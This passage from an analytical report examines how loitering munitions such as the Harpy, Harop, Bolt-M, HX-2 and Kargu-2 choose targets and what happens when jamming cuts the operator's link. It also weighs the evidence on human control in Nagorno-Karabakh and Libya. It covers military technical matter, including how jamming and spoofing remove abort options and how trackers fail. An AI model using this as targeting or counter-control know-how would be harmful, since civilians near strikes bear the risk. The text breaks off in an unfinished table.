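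The narrow-mission argument also has some merit. A profile that fits few civilian objects lowers *r*, and air-defence radars are mostly military equipment, whereas a profile for "vehicle" or "person" would match civilians everywhere. A Harpy is therefore much less likely to select an unlawful target than a similar weapon designed to attack trucks. But a narrow profile doesn't protect the people in the farmhouse or return the choice of target to a person.

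Some of the disagreement is about what "autonomous" means. Scharre, in *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*, describes two definitions. Under the first, a weapon is autonomous if the machine, rather than a person, selects the target, which includes the Harpy. The second reserves the word for machines with more advanced reasoning, which excludes it. Scharre prefers the first because nobody can say how much reasoning is enough, and because simple machines can also go badly wrong. In 2003 the American Patriot air-defence system, which most people would call merely automated, shot down friendly aircraft in two incidents and killed their pilots. The first definition is also more useful here because people worry about losing human control over the choice of target. The Pentagon's definition follows it too, though CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that a presidential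 memorandum in June 2026 ordered an update of the directive containing that definition.

Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares radar-hunting munitions to mines in the air, since both wait for something to trigger their sensors. Unlike a mine, which can wait for decades where someone put it, a Harpy can wait only for hours but can carry its warhead to any matching radar in the area.

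Scharre also asks why so few armies have bought weapons like this when the technology is decades old. In the 1980s, the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that searched for Soviet ships. Navy officers told Scharre that it left service because nobody was sure how to use it. Without knowing roughly where the Soviet ships were, crews didn't know where to fire it. Scharre adds that armed forces have their own reasons to want a person involved, because a weapon that hits the wrong thing wastes money and may kill friendly troops.

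### Use in combat

IAI claims "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" for the Harpy, but gives no dates, places or numbers. The Harop's brochure contains the same phrase. IAI-sponsored text in Naval News claims that hundreds of Harops achieved 98% mission success, but it doesn't define success and gives no such figure for the Harpy. One widely reported Harop strike, on a bus carrying Armenian soldiers in 2016, can't have relied on radar homing unless the bus carried a transmitter.

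The best recent candidate for a Harpy attack was in the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. India's government press office, PIB, said Indian forces targeted air-defence radars and systems at several places in Pakistan on the morning of 8 May and neutralized one at Lahore. India didn't say what weapons it had used, according to TWZ's *Israeli-Made Harop Attack Drones Launched By India By The Dozens, Pakistan Claims* (2025). Pakistan said India had launched Harops.

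Indian reports differ on which weapon India used. On the day of the attack, *India's Harpy Drones target enemy radar systems in Pakistan* (Nautiyal, 2025) cited a report from the news agency ANI that India had used Harpys. A newspaper article in a collection of press clippings from DRDO (2025), India's defence research organization, quotes unnamed "official sources" saying that Harops had attacked air defences in Karachi and Lahore. SSPC (2025), an Indian research group, called the use of either weapon speculation because official sources hadn't confirmed which systems took part. India owns both weapons, so both reports could be true.

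The mode of attack isn't publicly known. The ANI report mentions that a Harpy can seek and strike radars autonomously, but only as a general description of the weapon, not of the attack at Lahore. If the weapon was a Harop, an operator probably chose the radar on video, whereas a Harpy probably homed in without anyone approving that final choice, although its crew could have sent it to a small area around a site they had already identified. Wreckage might show which model hit the radar, since a camera and a radar seeker look quite different, but only India's mission records could show how large an area the crew had set and whether they had a particular radar in mind.

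## What the weapon does when the link to its operator is lost

A Harpy can find and attack radars without a link to an operator. A camera-guided munition normally needs one, so somebody has to decide before launch what it should do if the link fails. The manufacturer may build one response into the software or let the crew choose, and either decision may be the last one by a human that affects the attack.

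### Jamming of navigation and of the data link

"Jamming" can mean interference with satellite navigation or with the data link, and the two take away different human powers.

A munition that loses satellite navigation may drift from its planned position, but the operator still has the video and can redirect it, approve a target and abort. Young told Osborn that a Switchblade operator who has a video link and knows the terrain doesn't really need GPS. Jamming GPS mainly affects earlier decisions that people specified as coordinates, such as the holding area or a fixed point to strike.

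False signals can be worse than noise, because a receiver overwhelmed by noise at least reports that it has no position. With convincing false signals, the munition could fly to the wrong village while the operator's map shows it over the right one. An operator watching the video might notice, but nobody would if the weapon flew to its coordinates unwatched. Some munitions have another way to navigate. The HX-2, made by the German company Helsing, compares live camera images with a digital map, according to Navy Leaders' *Helsing Launches HX-2 Strike Drone From Littoral Boat For First Time*. This presumably works less well in fog or over unbroken snow.

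If the data link is jammed, the area and route that people set before launch still apply, but nobody can redirect the munition, approve a new target or abort. Video and commands travel in opposite directions, and one can fail without the other. If only the video fails, the operator can still send an abort, and probably should. If only the command channel fails, the operator can watch the strike but can't stop it.

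Hills and buildings can also cut the link late in a dive, and TWZ's *Bolt-M Aims To Make Kamikaze Drone Attacks More User Friendly, Effective* adds that target vehicles may carry short-range jammers. The link is therefore especially likely to fail between the operator's approval of the target and impact, when the only human control left is to abort.

AeroVironment has put much of its effort into preventing the loss of the link. Osborn describes radios that hop between frequencies, and Young said the company can now change a Switchblade's radio quickly during production. AeroVironment says on its web page *Switchblade 600 Block 2* that operators can control the weapon "despite jamming, interference, or degraded communications". Keeping the link preserves human control better than any response to losing it, but no radio works everywhere, so the munition still needs a way to respond when the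 link is lost.

### Four possible responses

| Response | What a person has approved | Can anyone still abort? |
|---|---|---|
| End the mission | No attack | No need, since the attack is over |
| Return to loitering | No attack until the link returns | No need while it circles; yes, once the link is back |
| Continue to the marked object | One object, as it appeared before the link failed | No |
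| Search for a new object of a permitted class | An area, a period and a type of target | No |

A munition that ends its mission can fly home, ditch in a chosen place or destroy itself. This is the safest response for people near the target, though a warhead that explodes or comes down elsewhere can still hurt someone. It also makes the weapon easier to defeat, because an enemy only has to jam the link.

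Returning to loitering keeps the attack possible. When the link comes back, the operator can look again and should have to reapprove the target, since the scene may have changed. If the munition resumes its dive by itself because it still has the old target mark, loitering has only delayed an attack that nobody can stop. A munition circling inside the jammed area may also run out of battery before the link returns, so it needs a further response for that case.

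If the weapon continues to the marked object after losing the link, it behaves much like an ordinary homing missile for the rest of its flight. A person chose the target, but an operator who expected to be able to abort may have approved an attack they would otherwise have refused. A sensible rule would be to approve a target only if the strike would be acceptable even if it could not be aborted.

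If the weapon searches for a new object after losing the link, the operator also no longer chooses the target. The user approves the search before launch, much as a Harpy's user does, but the target profile might describe trucks instead of radar signals.

A munition could return to loitering if the link fails before approval and continue if it fails afterwards. It also has to distinguish a lost link from a brief interruption, usually by waiting for a set time. At a dive speed of 50 m/s, it travels 50 m during a one-second wait.

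### What Anduril and Helsing say

The Bolt-M, a small loitering munition from the American company Anduril, is the clearest example of a weapon that continues to a marked object. An operator picks a target and sets the angle of attack. According to the company's release, *Anduril Unveils Bolt & Bolt-M Drones*, onboard software will then "maintain terminal guidance even if connectivity is lost with the operator". Company officials told DefenseScoop the same. Aviation Today (2024) also lists a "safe return to base" function. This would suit a Bolt-M that lost its link before anyone had ordered a strike, but a lost link doesn't necessarily trigger it.

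Russian developers say their Tyuvik attack drone can strike by itself after an operator has determined the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

Young's account of the Switchblade is less clear. He said that once the weapon has locked onto a target on video, it doesn't need "GPS or anything" to attack it, then added that it does need a radio link. The Switchblade may need the link only until it locks on, or it may break off the attack if it loses contact.

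Helsing's statements about the HX-2 are harder to reconcile. UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* reports a briefing by co-chief executive Niklas Köhler. The HX-2 receives a target report with coordinates and a description, such as "main battle tank in position". After the operator orders the launch, the HX-2 flies to the area and finds the target. Once the operator confirms the target, the weapon attacks by itself. Helsing calls this having an operator "on the loop", although a weapon that waits for a person's approval normally counts as having a human *in* the loop.

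That confirmation needs a data link. Yet Helsing also says that its software makes the HX-2 "immune to electronic warfare". Janes takes this to mean that the weapon could still search for, identify and engage targets after losing the link to its operator. New Atlas quotes Helsing as saying that a human always controls the "critical decisions", and Navy Leaders reports that a person stays in the loop for all strike decisions.

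These statements are compatible if the operator confirms the tank before the link fails and the HX-2 only has to find the same tank again, which fits New Atlas's use of the word "re-identify". But a jammer could also break the link before the operator confirms anything. The HX-2 would then have to hold its attack, which would mean it isn't really immune to jamming, or treat the launch order as approval. If it treated the launch order as approval, a person would have approved only a description and a place, and the HX-2 might attack a different tank that had parked there since.

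### Tracking and recognition

A munition that has lost its link needs target tracking to continue to an object already marked, and target recognition to search for a new one. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* treats these as separate functions and notes that systems with such functions typically don't find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves.

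A tracker stores the image pattern inside the operator's mark, looks for the closest match nearby in the next frame, and repeats this many times a second. It keeps updating the pattern because a truck, for example, looks larger and changes shape as the munition approaches. The software can do this without classifying the object as a truck. Anduril calls this "target-agnostic object tracking" in a release carried by ASDNews, *Anduril Unveils Bolt & Bolt-M* (2024).

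Developers train recognition software on many labelled pictures, and it then marks objects in new pictures, giving each a class and a confidence score. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes the Swedish software company's own drone system. After detecting objects, the system estimates where each one is, ranks them by factors such as class, number of sightings and confidence, and steers toward the one with the highest score. If an object with a higher score appears, the system can change targets without an operator's approval.

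Tracking fails when the software loses the pattern or follows the wrong one. A truck that drives behind a barn at 50 km/h and stays hidden for ten seconds could reappear anywhere within about 140 m. If two similar trucks pass close together, the tracker may switch from one to the other. It can also drift, taking in a little more background with each update until it is tracking a hedge instead of the target. Köhler said that if a vehicle's crew fires smoke during the final approach, the HX-2 can't correct for the vehicle's movement and will miss. Helsing may later train it to make another approach once the smoke clears.

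A tracking error becomes more dangerous after the link fails because the operator can no longer see the tracker jump and correct it.

Target recognition fails in different ways. A wooden decoy may have the shape of a real target, and a civilian lorry may resemble an army one or be the same type. Scaleout warns that Arctic conditions, camouflage and new kinds of target will degrade a recognition model's performance over time.

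Designers can combine tracking and recognition so that the weapon can find its target again after a barn or hedge has hidden it. When Scaleout's system loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position, keeps looking, and resumes the attack when it detects the target again above a set level of confidence. But a detector trained to find a class of vehicle may not be able to tell whether this is the same vehicle. If a different truck has come out from behind the barn, the system could attack it, which would extend a person's approval of one truck to the whole class without anyone having decided to do so.

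### Test results

It is hard to tell from public test results how often these errors happen. Switzerland tested attack drones in December 2025 at a mountain range with narrow valleys and bad weather. Kai Holtmann, who heads the task force responsible, told Janes that they had "a lot of difficulties" with target recognition, partly because of patchy backgrounds of snow and rock. His comment is useful evidence because it comes from a tester rather than a seller, but it doesn't include an error rate.

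Köhler said that calibrating a system like the HX-2 takes 3,000 to 4,000 test flights, many of which Helsing replaces with simulation. He declined to discuss reported trials by the German and British armed forces. Even a munition that destroyed every object it selected could select the wrong ones, such as buses.

A confidence score can't replace the operator's judgment when the link is lost. *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones…* (Pixel Magazine, 2026) describes a demonstration of Scaleout's software in which the screen showed the name of a military vehicle and a probability of 89% before the drone automatically released its weapon. That figure is the model's score for one object, and it would reliably show how often such identifications are correct only if the developers had checked the scores against many similar scenes.

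A known error rate can be misleading, because the share of targets chosen wrongly also depends on how many civilian trucks are in the area. Suppose software correctly labels 95% of army trucks and mistakes 5% of civilian trucks for army ones. In an area with two army trucks and 40 civilian ones, it will on average label 1.9 army trucks and 2 civilian trucks as targets, so slightly more than half of its choices will be wrong. In a column of army trucks with no civilian traffic, none of its choices would be wrong in this way.

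### The truck at 1,000 metres

Suppose an operator marks an army truck and orders the attack when a munition is 1,000 m away, flying at 50 m/s. The link fails eight seconds later, when the munition is 600 m from the truck. After another six seconds, the munition is 300 m away and a group of civilians reaches the truck. The munition would hit six seconds after that. An HX-2 at its top speed of 220 km/h would cover the last 300 m in about five seconds.

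With a working link, the operator could probably have stopped the attack. Even by the Army's cautious figure for the Switchblade, the abort distance at this speed is about 265 m, which would have left a little under a second to spare.

The operator might also have seen the civilians coming. If they were walking, they were about 20 m from the truck when the operator marked it, and a wide enough picture would have shown them. If they came by car at 50 km/h, they were nearly 200 m away and probably out of view.

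**End the mission.** If the munition waits one second to make sure the link is gone, it starts to pull up at about 550 m, five seconds before the civilians arrive, and the attack harms neither them nor the truck. If it then destroys itself, it does so roughly 300 m above the ground in a 33-degree dive, and the debris still falls to the ground. If the link had failed in the last 75 m, the one-second wait and the half-second turn would have left no time to miss the truck.

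A munition that **returns to loitering** pulls up at the same point and circles. If the link comes back two minutes later, the operator sees people around the truck and can wait for them to leave or choose another target. A Switchblade 300 Block 20 at full range might have no battery left by then.

A munition set to **continue to the marked object** hits the truck 12 seconds after the link fails, with the civilians beside it. The tracker may have worked perfectly. The operator approved an attack on a truck with nobody near it. Approving it at 1,000 m was reasonable if the operator had looked properly. But the army may have chosen a loitering munition for this street because it expected the operator to be able to abort the attack.

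If the munition searches for a new object, the outcome depends on how its software ranks possible targets. The truck may still rank first, which leaves the civilians in the same danger as before. Or the munition may turn toward a vehicle 400 m away that the operator never saw. If that vehicle is a radar truck in an empty field, the civilians survive by luck. If it is a delivery van that the software has misclassified, different civilians die in an attack that nobody approved.

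Software could also stop an attack after the link is lost, by making the munition break off if its camera detects people near the target. AeroVironment's patented scene-change function might do this. Such a check wouldn't help in attacks on soldiers, because the targets are themselves people, and a small infrared image might not show anyone until it was too late to break off. In the truck example, though, the software would have had nearly six seconds to act.

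### The Swedish test

A drone in Sweden has carried out most of the steps needed to search for a target without an operator. The test took place in January, and news of it spread in September 2026. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), which relays a TechRadar report, a BAE Systems drone called ALMA flew over a test range using Scaleout's software. It detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive charge. ALMA wasn't strictly a loitering munition, because it dropped a charge instead of crashing into the vehicle, but its method of choosing a target would work for one.

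People defined the mission, set its limits and pressed a button to start it, and a pilot stood by but never intervened. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, TechRadar, 2026) describes the drone as relying on a "human-drawn map", which presumably marked the area where it could attack. "NATO-backed" means that a NATO programme for new technology selected Scaleout, a spin-off from Uppsala University (*Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO*, Uppsala University, 2025).

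The radio link stayed up throughout the test, although Downing (2026) advertises "zero external comms" in the headline of *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. Both accounts can be true if the software did not use the link. With the link up, a person could apparently have taken over, so there was a human on the loop. If a jammer had cut the link, the same software could have carried out the same attack with the human out of the loop.

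Scaleout's own account from February differs somewhat. It names a different drone, the Airolit S1, and lists a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle as targets. It also places the mission "deep in the Swedish arctic" but gives the test site as Karlskoga, about 800 km south of the Arctic Circle. InternetUA mentions a three-day event at Karlskoga with around 20 companies, so there may have been more than one flight or drone.

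The conditions were hard, at −18 °C with snow and heavy fog that Scaleout says challenged its detection models. It reports that the drone's estimates of target positions settled to within one or two metres. It gives no misidentification rate, and its list of targets includes no civilian vehicles. A single successful attack shows that the sequence can work but gives almost no information about how often it fails. To be 95% confident that the software picks a wrong target less than 1% of the time, testers would need about 300 independent trials without an error in realistic conditions.

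### Approval by area and time

The Swedish test raises the question of whether a person who limits where and when a weapon may attack still needs to approve each target. At sea, a commander might know that every vessel in a small area is an enemy warship, so checking each one again on video would add little. On land, a recent reconnaissance flight might similarly show a stretch of trenches and armoured vehicles with no civilians for several kilometres.

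How well such limits work depends on how many civilians enter the area. The table gives the average number of civilian vehicles that the software would mistake for targets on a road that carries 60 of them an hour and on a deserted strip near the front where one passes each day. Both figures again use the invented 5% error rate for civilian vehicles.

| Area | In 10 minutes | In 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
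| Road with 60 civilian vehicles an hour | 0.5 | 24 |
| Strip with one civilian vehicle a day | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

One munition can strike only once, but on the road it would have about a 40% chance of encountering a wrong target within ten minutes. Cutting the software's error rate from 5% to 1% reduces the expected number of wrong targets fivefold, while moving from the road to the strip reduces it by a factor of 1,440. Strict limits on place and time can therefore protect civilians more than better recognition software, at least from this kind of mistake.

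The traffic estimate is the weak point, because a road that was empty all week may fill with families an hour after fighting reaches the next village. Even when the average risk is low, the limits can't stop a particular strike if civilians appear, whereas an operator with a link could. If the truck from the earlier example had stood in an approved area during an approved hour, the civilians who walked up to it would still have died.

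On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone trying to reach a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall, and its wreckage killed three civilians, according to the Ukrainian account in Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found readable object-recognition software in the wreckage and believe Russia let AI choose the final target. The software shows that the drone could recognize objects, but doesn't by itself prove that no operator had approved the target. Because the crash caused the deaths, the three civilians would have been in danger even if the drone had classified everything correctly.

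Area and time limits can reasonably replace approval of each target only if someone has recently checked that the area contains almost nothing but targets and the weapon will attack within minutes. They are a poor substitute in a town or over a long search. In most other places, they are better used in addition to individual approval, because they limit what the weapon can hit if its software or operator makes a mistake.

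Jamming can weaken the area limit as well. To stay inside a boundary, a munition has to measure its position, whereas a time limit needs only an onboard clock. False satellite signals that shift its measured position by 2 km also shift the permitted area by 2 km, perhaps from a trench line to a village. Camera-based navigation could catch the error. An operator watching the video could too, but the enemy may be jamming the data link at the same time.

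## Whether people chose the targets in Nagorno-Karabakh and Libya

Writers often cite Nagorno-Karabakh and Libya as places where loitering munitions may already have chosen their own targets. Nagorno-Karabakh is a region inside Azerbaijan's recognized borders that Armenian forces took in the early 1990s. Azerbaijan used loitering munitions there during four days of fighting in April 2016 and a 44-day war in autumn 2020. In Libya, forces backing the government in Tripoli used Turkish-made loitering munitions in 2020 against forces loyal to General Khalifa Haftar. There is fairly good evidence that these weapons were present in both places, but much less evidence of how they were controlled.

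### The bus in April 2016

On 4 April 2016 an RFE/RL journalist in Nagorno-Karabakh filmed a drone that military observers thought was probably a Harop. The footage, which accompanies RFE/RL's *Nagorno-Karabakh Witnesses Debut Of 'Kamikaze Drone'*, shows it diving behind the crest of a hill, which hides whatever it hit. *Kamikaze drone filmed in Nagorno-Karabakh conflict* (Peck, 2016) reports that a loud explosion followed.

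Armenia's defence ministry announced that an Azerbaijani drone had struck a bus carrying volunteers to the fighting, killing seven. Garibov's *Karabakh* (2016) reports that one of the wounded died in hospital later that month. The first Armenian reports don't fit a Harop very well, so the film may not show this strike. ANCA's *Azeris Attack Bus Carrying Combat Volunteers, Killing 7* (2016) relays a statement by the ministry's spokesman that a rocket fired from a drone hit the bus, but a Harop fires no rockets. PanARMENIAN.Net's *At least 5 volunteers killed as Azeri drone hits Armenian bus* mentions only a "combat drone" and dates the strike to "Monday, April 5", although that Monday was the 4th.

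Early battlefield reports are often muddled, and a witness could easily mistake a diving Harop for a rocket. But Garibov also names two types of drone in Azerbaijan's fleet that could carry missiles, so we can't rule out a rocket.

Other evidence makes a Harop plausible. The USC Institute of Armenian Studies counts more than half a dozen Harop attacks that April. Three of them are believed to have killed at least eleven people, including nine volunteers. Unofficial Azerbaijani sources claimed six precise Harop strikes, including one on an assembly point for soldiers, but Garibov's list of the targets doesn't mention a bus.

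If a Harop did hit the bus, a person probably chose the target. A bus doesn't transmit radar signals, and IAI describes the Harop as a weapon whose operator selects targets using its camera. Bode and Watts quote a magazine's suggestion that the volunteers may have been the first people killed by a "killer robot", but rightly note that this is hard to assess without details of the strike.

What the operator knew is less clear. A bus full of volunteers looks like any other bus from above. Azerbaijan may have had intelligence about the passengers, or the operator may have assumed that any bus on that road was carrying troops. A recording of the Harop's video could show the operator's view of the bus, but not what the operator had been told about the passengers.

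### Three loitering munitions in the 2020 war

By 2020 Azerbaijan had about 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers, according to estimates Bode and Watts take from SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks arms transfers. Two employees of the Orbiter 1K's maker reportedly refused to use it against Armenian troops in 2017. Azerbaijan seems to have used its loitering munitions mainly against radars and missile launchers at first, and later against artillery, armoured vehicles, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas.

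The evidence varies by type of munition. A video from October 2020 appears to show a Harop destroying a radar from an S-300 long-range air-defence system, and an adviser to Azerbaijan's president publicly praised the Harop. Pictures on social media appear to show a crashed Orbiter 1K. Oryx, a blog that counts military losses from photographs and video, recorded that Armenian forces had captured three crashed SkyStrikers. One newspaper claimed that Azerbaijan used SkyStrikers extensively against moving vehicles, but this is unconfirmed.

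A photograph of a burnt-out tank seldom shows which weapon destroyed it. Azerbaijan also had artillery and the Bayraktar TB2, a reusable Turkish drone that drops guided munitions. Oryx's list of Armenian losses therefore can't show how many vehicles each type of loitering munition hit, let alone how it selected them.

The makers of all three munitions describe them as having a human in the loop. An Elbit official said that approving a SkyStriker attack was "really just dragging an icon on the screen", but that doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the target first. Descriptions of the Orbiter 1K conflict. A 2015 article said that it could scan an area, detect a target and destroy it independently, but a later one said that its operator flies it or watches its video throughout the mission. Bode and Watts suggest that these weapons might be able to attack without a person assessing the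 target, but that armies currently operate them with a human in the loop. Their claim about current practice rests largely on what manufacturers say, so it is weak evidence of what Azerbaijani crews did.

Even with strong evidence that a person chose a target, we might not know whose orders that person followed. Nazaretyan (2021), in *Bayraktars Over Artsakh*, cites a military analyst who believes that Turkish crews operated Azerbaijan's TB2s. The USC Institute of Armenian Studies notes that outsiders do not know how far IAI's staff were involved in the 2016 Harop attacks.

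### The An-2 biplanes

Azerbaijan reportedly fitted remote controls to some Antonov An-2s, large, slow Soviet biplanes that farmers use for spraying crops, and flew them toward Armenian air defences as bait. An Armenian crew that switched on its radar to track one gave away its position. Azerbaijan could then attack with TB2s, Harops or artillery, according to *The 2020 Nagorno Karabakh War*, an article by Whelan, a Royal Air Force officer.

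Whelan also mentions that Armenia's systems couldn't combine their radar tracks into a shared picture. This probably helped the tactic, because a crew that couldn't rely on another unit's radar to watch an approaching aircraft presumably had to switch on its own.

The analyst Joël Postma, quoted by Bode and Watts, gives a more specific account, in which the Harop detected the radar's signal and flew into the radar. If so, the weapon may have selected its target without an operator. But IAI describes the Harop as camera-guided, and the standard version probably has no radar-homing mode. Postma also lists the SA-13 among the systems that engaged the biplanes, and it fires heat-seeking missiles and makes little use of radar. The original Harpy could have homed in on radars, but the estimates of Azerbaijan's loitering munitions don't include any.

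Suppose an SA-8, a vehicle that carries both a radar and missiles, starts tracking an approaching An-2. A munition with a radar seeker could home in on the signal. A listening post could instead locate the signal, and a Harop operator could fly the munition to the area, find the vehicle on camera and mark it. Or a TB2 crew could notice the smoke from the SA-8's missile and pass the vehicle's coordinates to the artillery. The SA-8 is destroyed in all three cases, but software may have picked it in the first, while a person picked it in the other two. Whelan describes videos of SA-8s whose radars were still turning when they were hit. This suggests that the radars were on, but we can't tell from it which method Azerbaijan used.

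Targets that emit no radar signals are better evidence of how targets were chosen, because a radar seeker cannot home in on them. CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* reports that Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, claimed his forces had destroyed seven S-300 launchers, two guidance stations and one radar. The launchers are separate vehicles with no radar of their own. If loitering munitions hit them, somebody must have supplied coordinates, or an operator or recognition software must have found them on camera. Aliyev may have exaggerated the numbers, and other weapons may have caused some of the losses. But the claim is a reason to doubt that radar homing explains most of Azerbaijan's success.

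Armenia also placed mock-ups beside some of its real air-defence systems. A seeker that homes in on radar signals would not steer toward a mock-up that emits none, so a munition that dived into one was almost certainly using a camera or coordinates.

### Jamming in 2020

Armenia and Russia tried to disrupt drones by jamming them, while Azerbaijan reportedly jammed Armenian radars so that their crews couldn't see the drones coming.

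| Jammer | User | Reported use and effect | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repellent-1 | Armenia | Meant to stop drones; failed, according to Armenia's prime minister | No public account of why it failed |
| Polye-21 | Armenia, with equipment from Russia | Disrupted Azerbaijani drones for four days | The figure seems to come from one Armenian general |
| Krasukha-4 | Russia, at its base in Gyumri, Armenia | Brought down nine TB2s | Unverified, and far above the documented losses |
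| Koral | Azerbaijan, with equipment from Turkey | Interfered with Armenian radars | Doesn't concern the munitions' own links |

CSIS gives the four-day figure without a source. Nazaretyan attributes it to Movses Hakobyan, a former chief of Armenia's general staff who was its chief military inspector during the war. Hakobyan said Azerbaijan then adapted and resumed its strikes. Nazaretyan repeats his account in a passage about TB2s, so it may not apply to loitering munitions. Four days would be about a tenth of the war. Whelan adds that Armenia used the system late, after losing much of its air defence.

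Polye-21 is generally described as jamming satellite navigation rather than data links. If that is right, operators could still have controlled the attacks through their data links. Azerbaijan may have adapted by changing its navigation equipment, routes or tactics. None of these accounts mentions a switch to autonomous attack.

The least believable claim is that Russian forces used the Krasukha-4 to bring down nine TB2s near Gyumri. bne IntelliNews' *Russia knocked Turkish drones out of sky in Armenia claims report* (2020) relays this story. According to Nazaretyan, Oryx could document only two TB2 losses in the whole war, and the French newspaper *Le Monde* put Azerbaijan's entire TB2 fleet at six. Another analyst thought Azerbaijan had ten or more, but even then it would have lost most of them near a Russian base far from the main fighting. Speculation that Russia had given Krasukhas to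 Armenia also remains unconfirmed.

Azerbaijan's own jamming may have mattered more. Rubin (2020), in *The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War*, suggests that electronic warfare which blinded Armenian radars may have been the key to Azerbaijan's victory, but admits that the picture was still unclear. Whelan likewise thinks that electronic warfare allowed slow drones to survive near air defences that should have been able to shoot them down. But jamming a radar doesn't cut a munition's data link, so it gives the user no reason to remove the operator. It may even help keep the operator in control, because a drone that survives longer gives its crew more time to watch.

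The 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war doesn't support the claim that jamming pushes loitering munitions toward autonomy. No good public evidence shows that jamming cut Azerbaijani munitions' links on a large scale, or that crews responded by letting software choose targets. At most, the war shows that weapons with some autonomous functions, such as navigation and tracking, were effective against an opponent whose jamming was weak. Azerbaijan had also bought its loitering munitions between 2014 and 2019, so Armenian jamming in 2020 can't explain their design. Buyers and manufacturers may still have expected jamming, and Azerbaijan might have made different choices if Armenia had kept up the disruption for all 44 days of the war.

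The Moscow Times (2020) published a sensible warning against drawing broad conclusions, because the jammers' performance in this war varied with the system, its operators and the circumstances. A war with stronger jammers would be a better test.

### What the UN panel wrote about Libya

The Kargu-2, a quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM, became famous because of one paragraph in the UN's 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), which covers breaches of the arms embargo. The paragraph describes an offensive by forces allied with the Tripoli government, which had Turkish support. According to the panel, armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating troops and supply convoys. The panel named the Kargu-2 as an example of these autonomous systems and also mentioned other loitering munitions.

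The panel wrote that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with their operators, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". Many news organizations took the passage as evidence that a drone had hunted people by itself. WRVO (2021), an American public radio station, noted that the Kargu-2 can operate autonomously or manually.

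The panel's use of "or" leaves it unclear whether a Kargu-2 or a remotely piloted drone made any particular attack. The panel described how the weapons had been programmed, but gave no example of an attack in which software chose the target. It also gave no place, date or number for Kargu-2 strikes. Some accounts date the event to March 2020, probably because the offensive began on 27 March, but the panel's list of embargo violations has the Kargu-2 identified on 27 May.

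It is also unclear whether the Kargu-2 killed anyone. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel didn't say for certain that such systems had killed people. The panel's phrase "significant casualties" refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, not to soldiers.

The phrase "without requiring data connectivity" could describe an attack on a point entered before launch, on an object that an operator had already marked, or on any object of a given class. The word "find" suggests a search for a class of target, but the panel may have been using a catchy phrase loosely.

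The panel didn't cite a source specifically for the programming claim. A footnote to the whole discussion lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two published analyses, the panel's own analysis and comments on social media. The panel said that it relied on corroborated evidence, and one of its confidential sources may have known exactly how crews set up the weapons, but readers can't check that.

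*Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, an article on the French military website Theatrum Belli, is more sceptical. It argues that the panel worked mostly at a distance and could hardly have established full autonomy without equipment to intercept the drones' radio traffic. This is a good reason not to treat the claim as proven, but investigators could also have learned whether the drones were autonomous from a crew member who described the settings, or by examining a weapon that failed to explode.

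The passage is also poor evidence that jamming led to autonomous use of the Kargu-2. The only jamming of drones that the panel described there was by the Turkish Koral system, which was on the same side as the Kargu-2 and neutralized Haftar's drones. An army's jamming can disrupt its own radios, which might be a reason to use weapons that don't need a link, but the panel didn't suggest that this had happened.

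The same list of violations includes a Harpy, identified in April 2020. Unlike the Kargu-2, the Harpy is openly advertised as fully autonomous, so anyone looking for an attack without an operator in Libya might have done better to investigate how it was used.

### How STM changed its description

STM denied that the Kargu-2 had made autonomous attacks in Libya. Its chief executive at the time, Hakan Güleryüz, said in June 2021 that the drone couldn't select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button". Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported the denial the following month. A company spokesperson also called the information in the UN report speculative and unverified.

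The company had previously described the weapon quite differently. Bode and Watts compared its promotional material from before and after the UN report:

| Subject | Before the UN report | After the UN report |
|---|---|---|
| Modes | "Both autonomous and manual modes" | Autonomous navigation, with the operator carrying out the strike |
| Name in promotional material | "Autonomous rotary wing attack drone" | "Rotary wing attack drone loitering munition system" |
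| Attack | "Fire-and-forget" after entry of the target's coordinates | "Man-in-the-Loop" |
| Recognition | Real-time target detection; deep learning | Still lists an "Automatic Target Recognition System" |

A 2018 company video showed the software apparently identifying a parked pick-up truck, which the drone then struck. The video doesn't show whether a person approved the attack in between. The reference to coordinates could also mean that an operator chose a point and the drone flew there. STM's old marketing therefore supports the panel's statement that the Kargu-2 could attack without a link, but it doesn't clearly show that the weapon could choose among targets by itself.

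Bode and Watts think that STM probably changed its language rather than the weapon, because the new wording followed soon after the bad publicity. This seems right, especially since target recognition stayed on the list of features. The newer statements also differ slightly from each other. Güleryüz said that the software was mostly for navigation but also distinguished between humans, animals and vehicles, while a press release that July described the drone's autonomy as limited to navigation.

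STM could also have changed the software to always wait for an operator without announcing it, and we would have to compare the versions to know. Even an accurate description of the design wouldn't show which settings the crews in Libya used, and STM had an obvious interest in denying that its product had operated autonomously. The most reasonable conclusion is that the Kargu-2 may have attacked without a data link in Libya, but nobody has publicly shown whether it chose a target without human input.

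### Evidence that could settle such cases

An investigator would need records from the particular attack, because the same weapon can work in more than one mode.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it might leave open |
|---|---|---|
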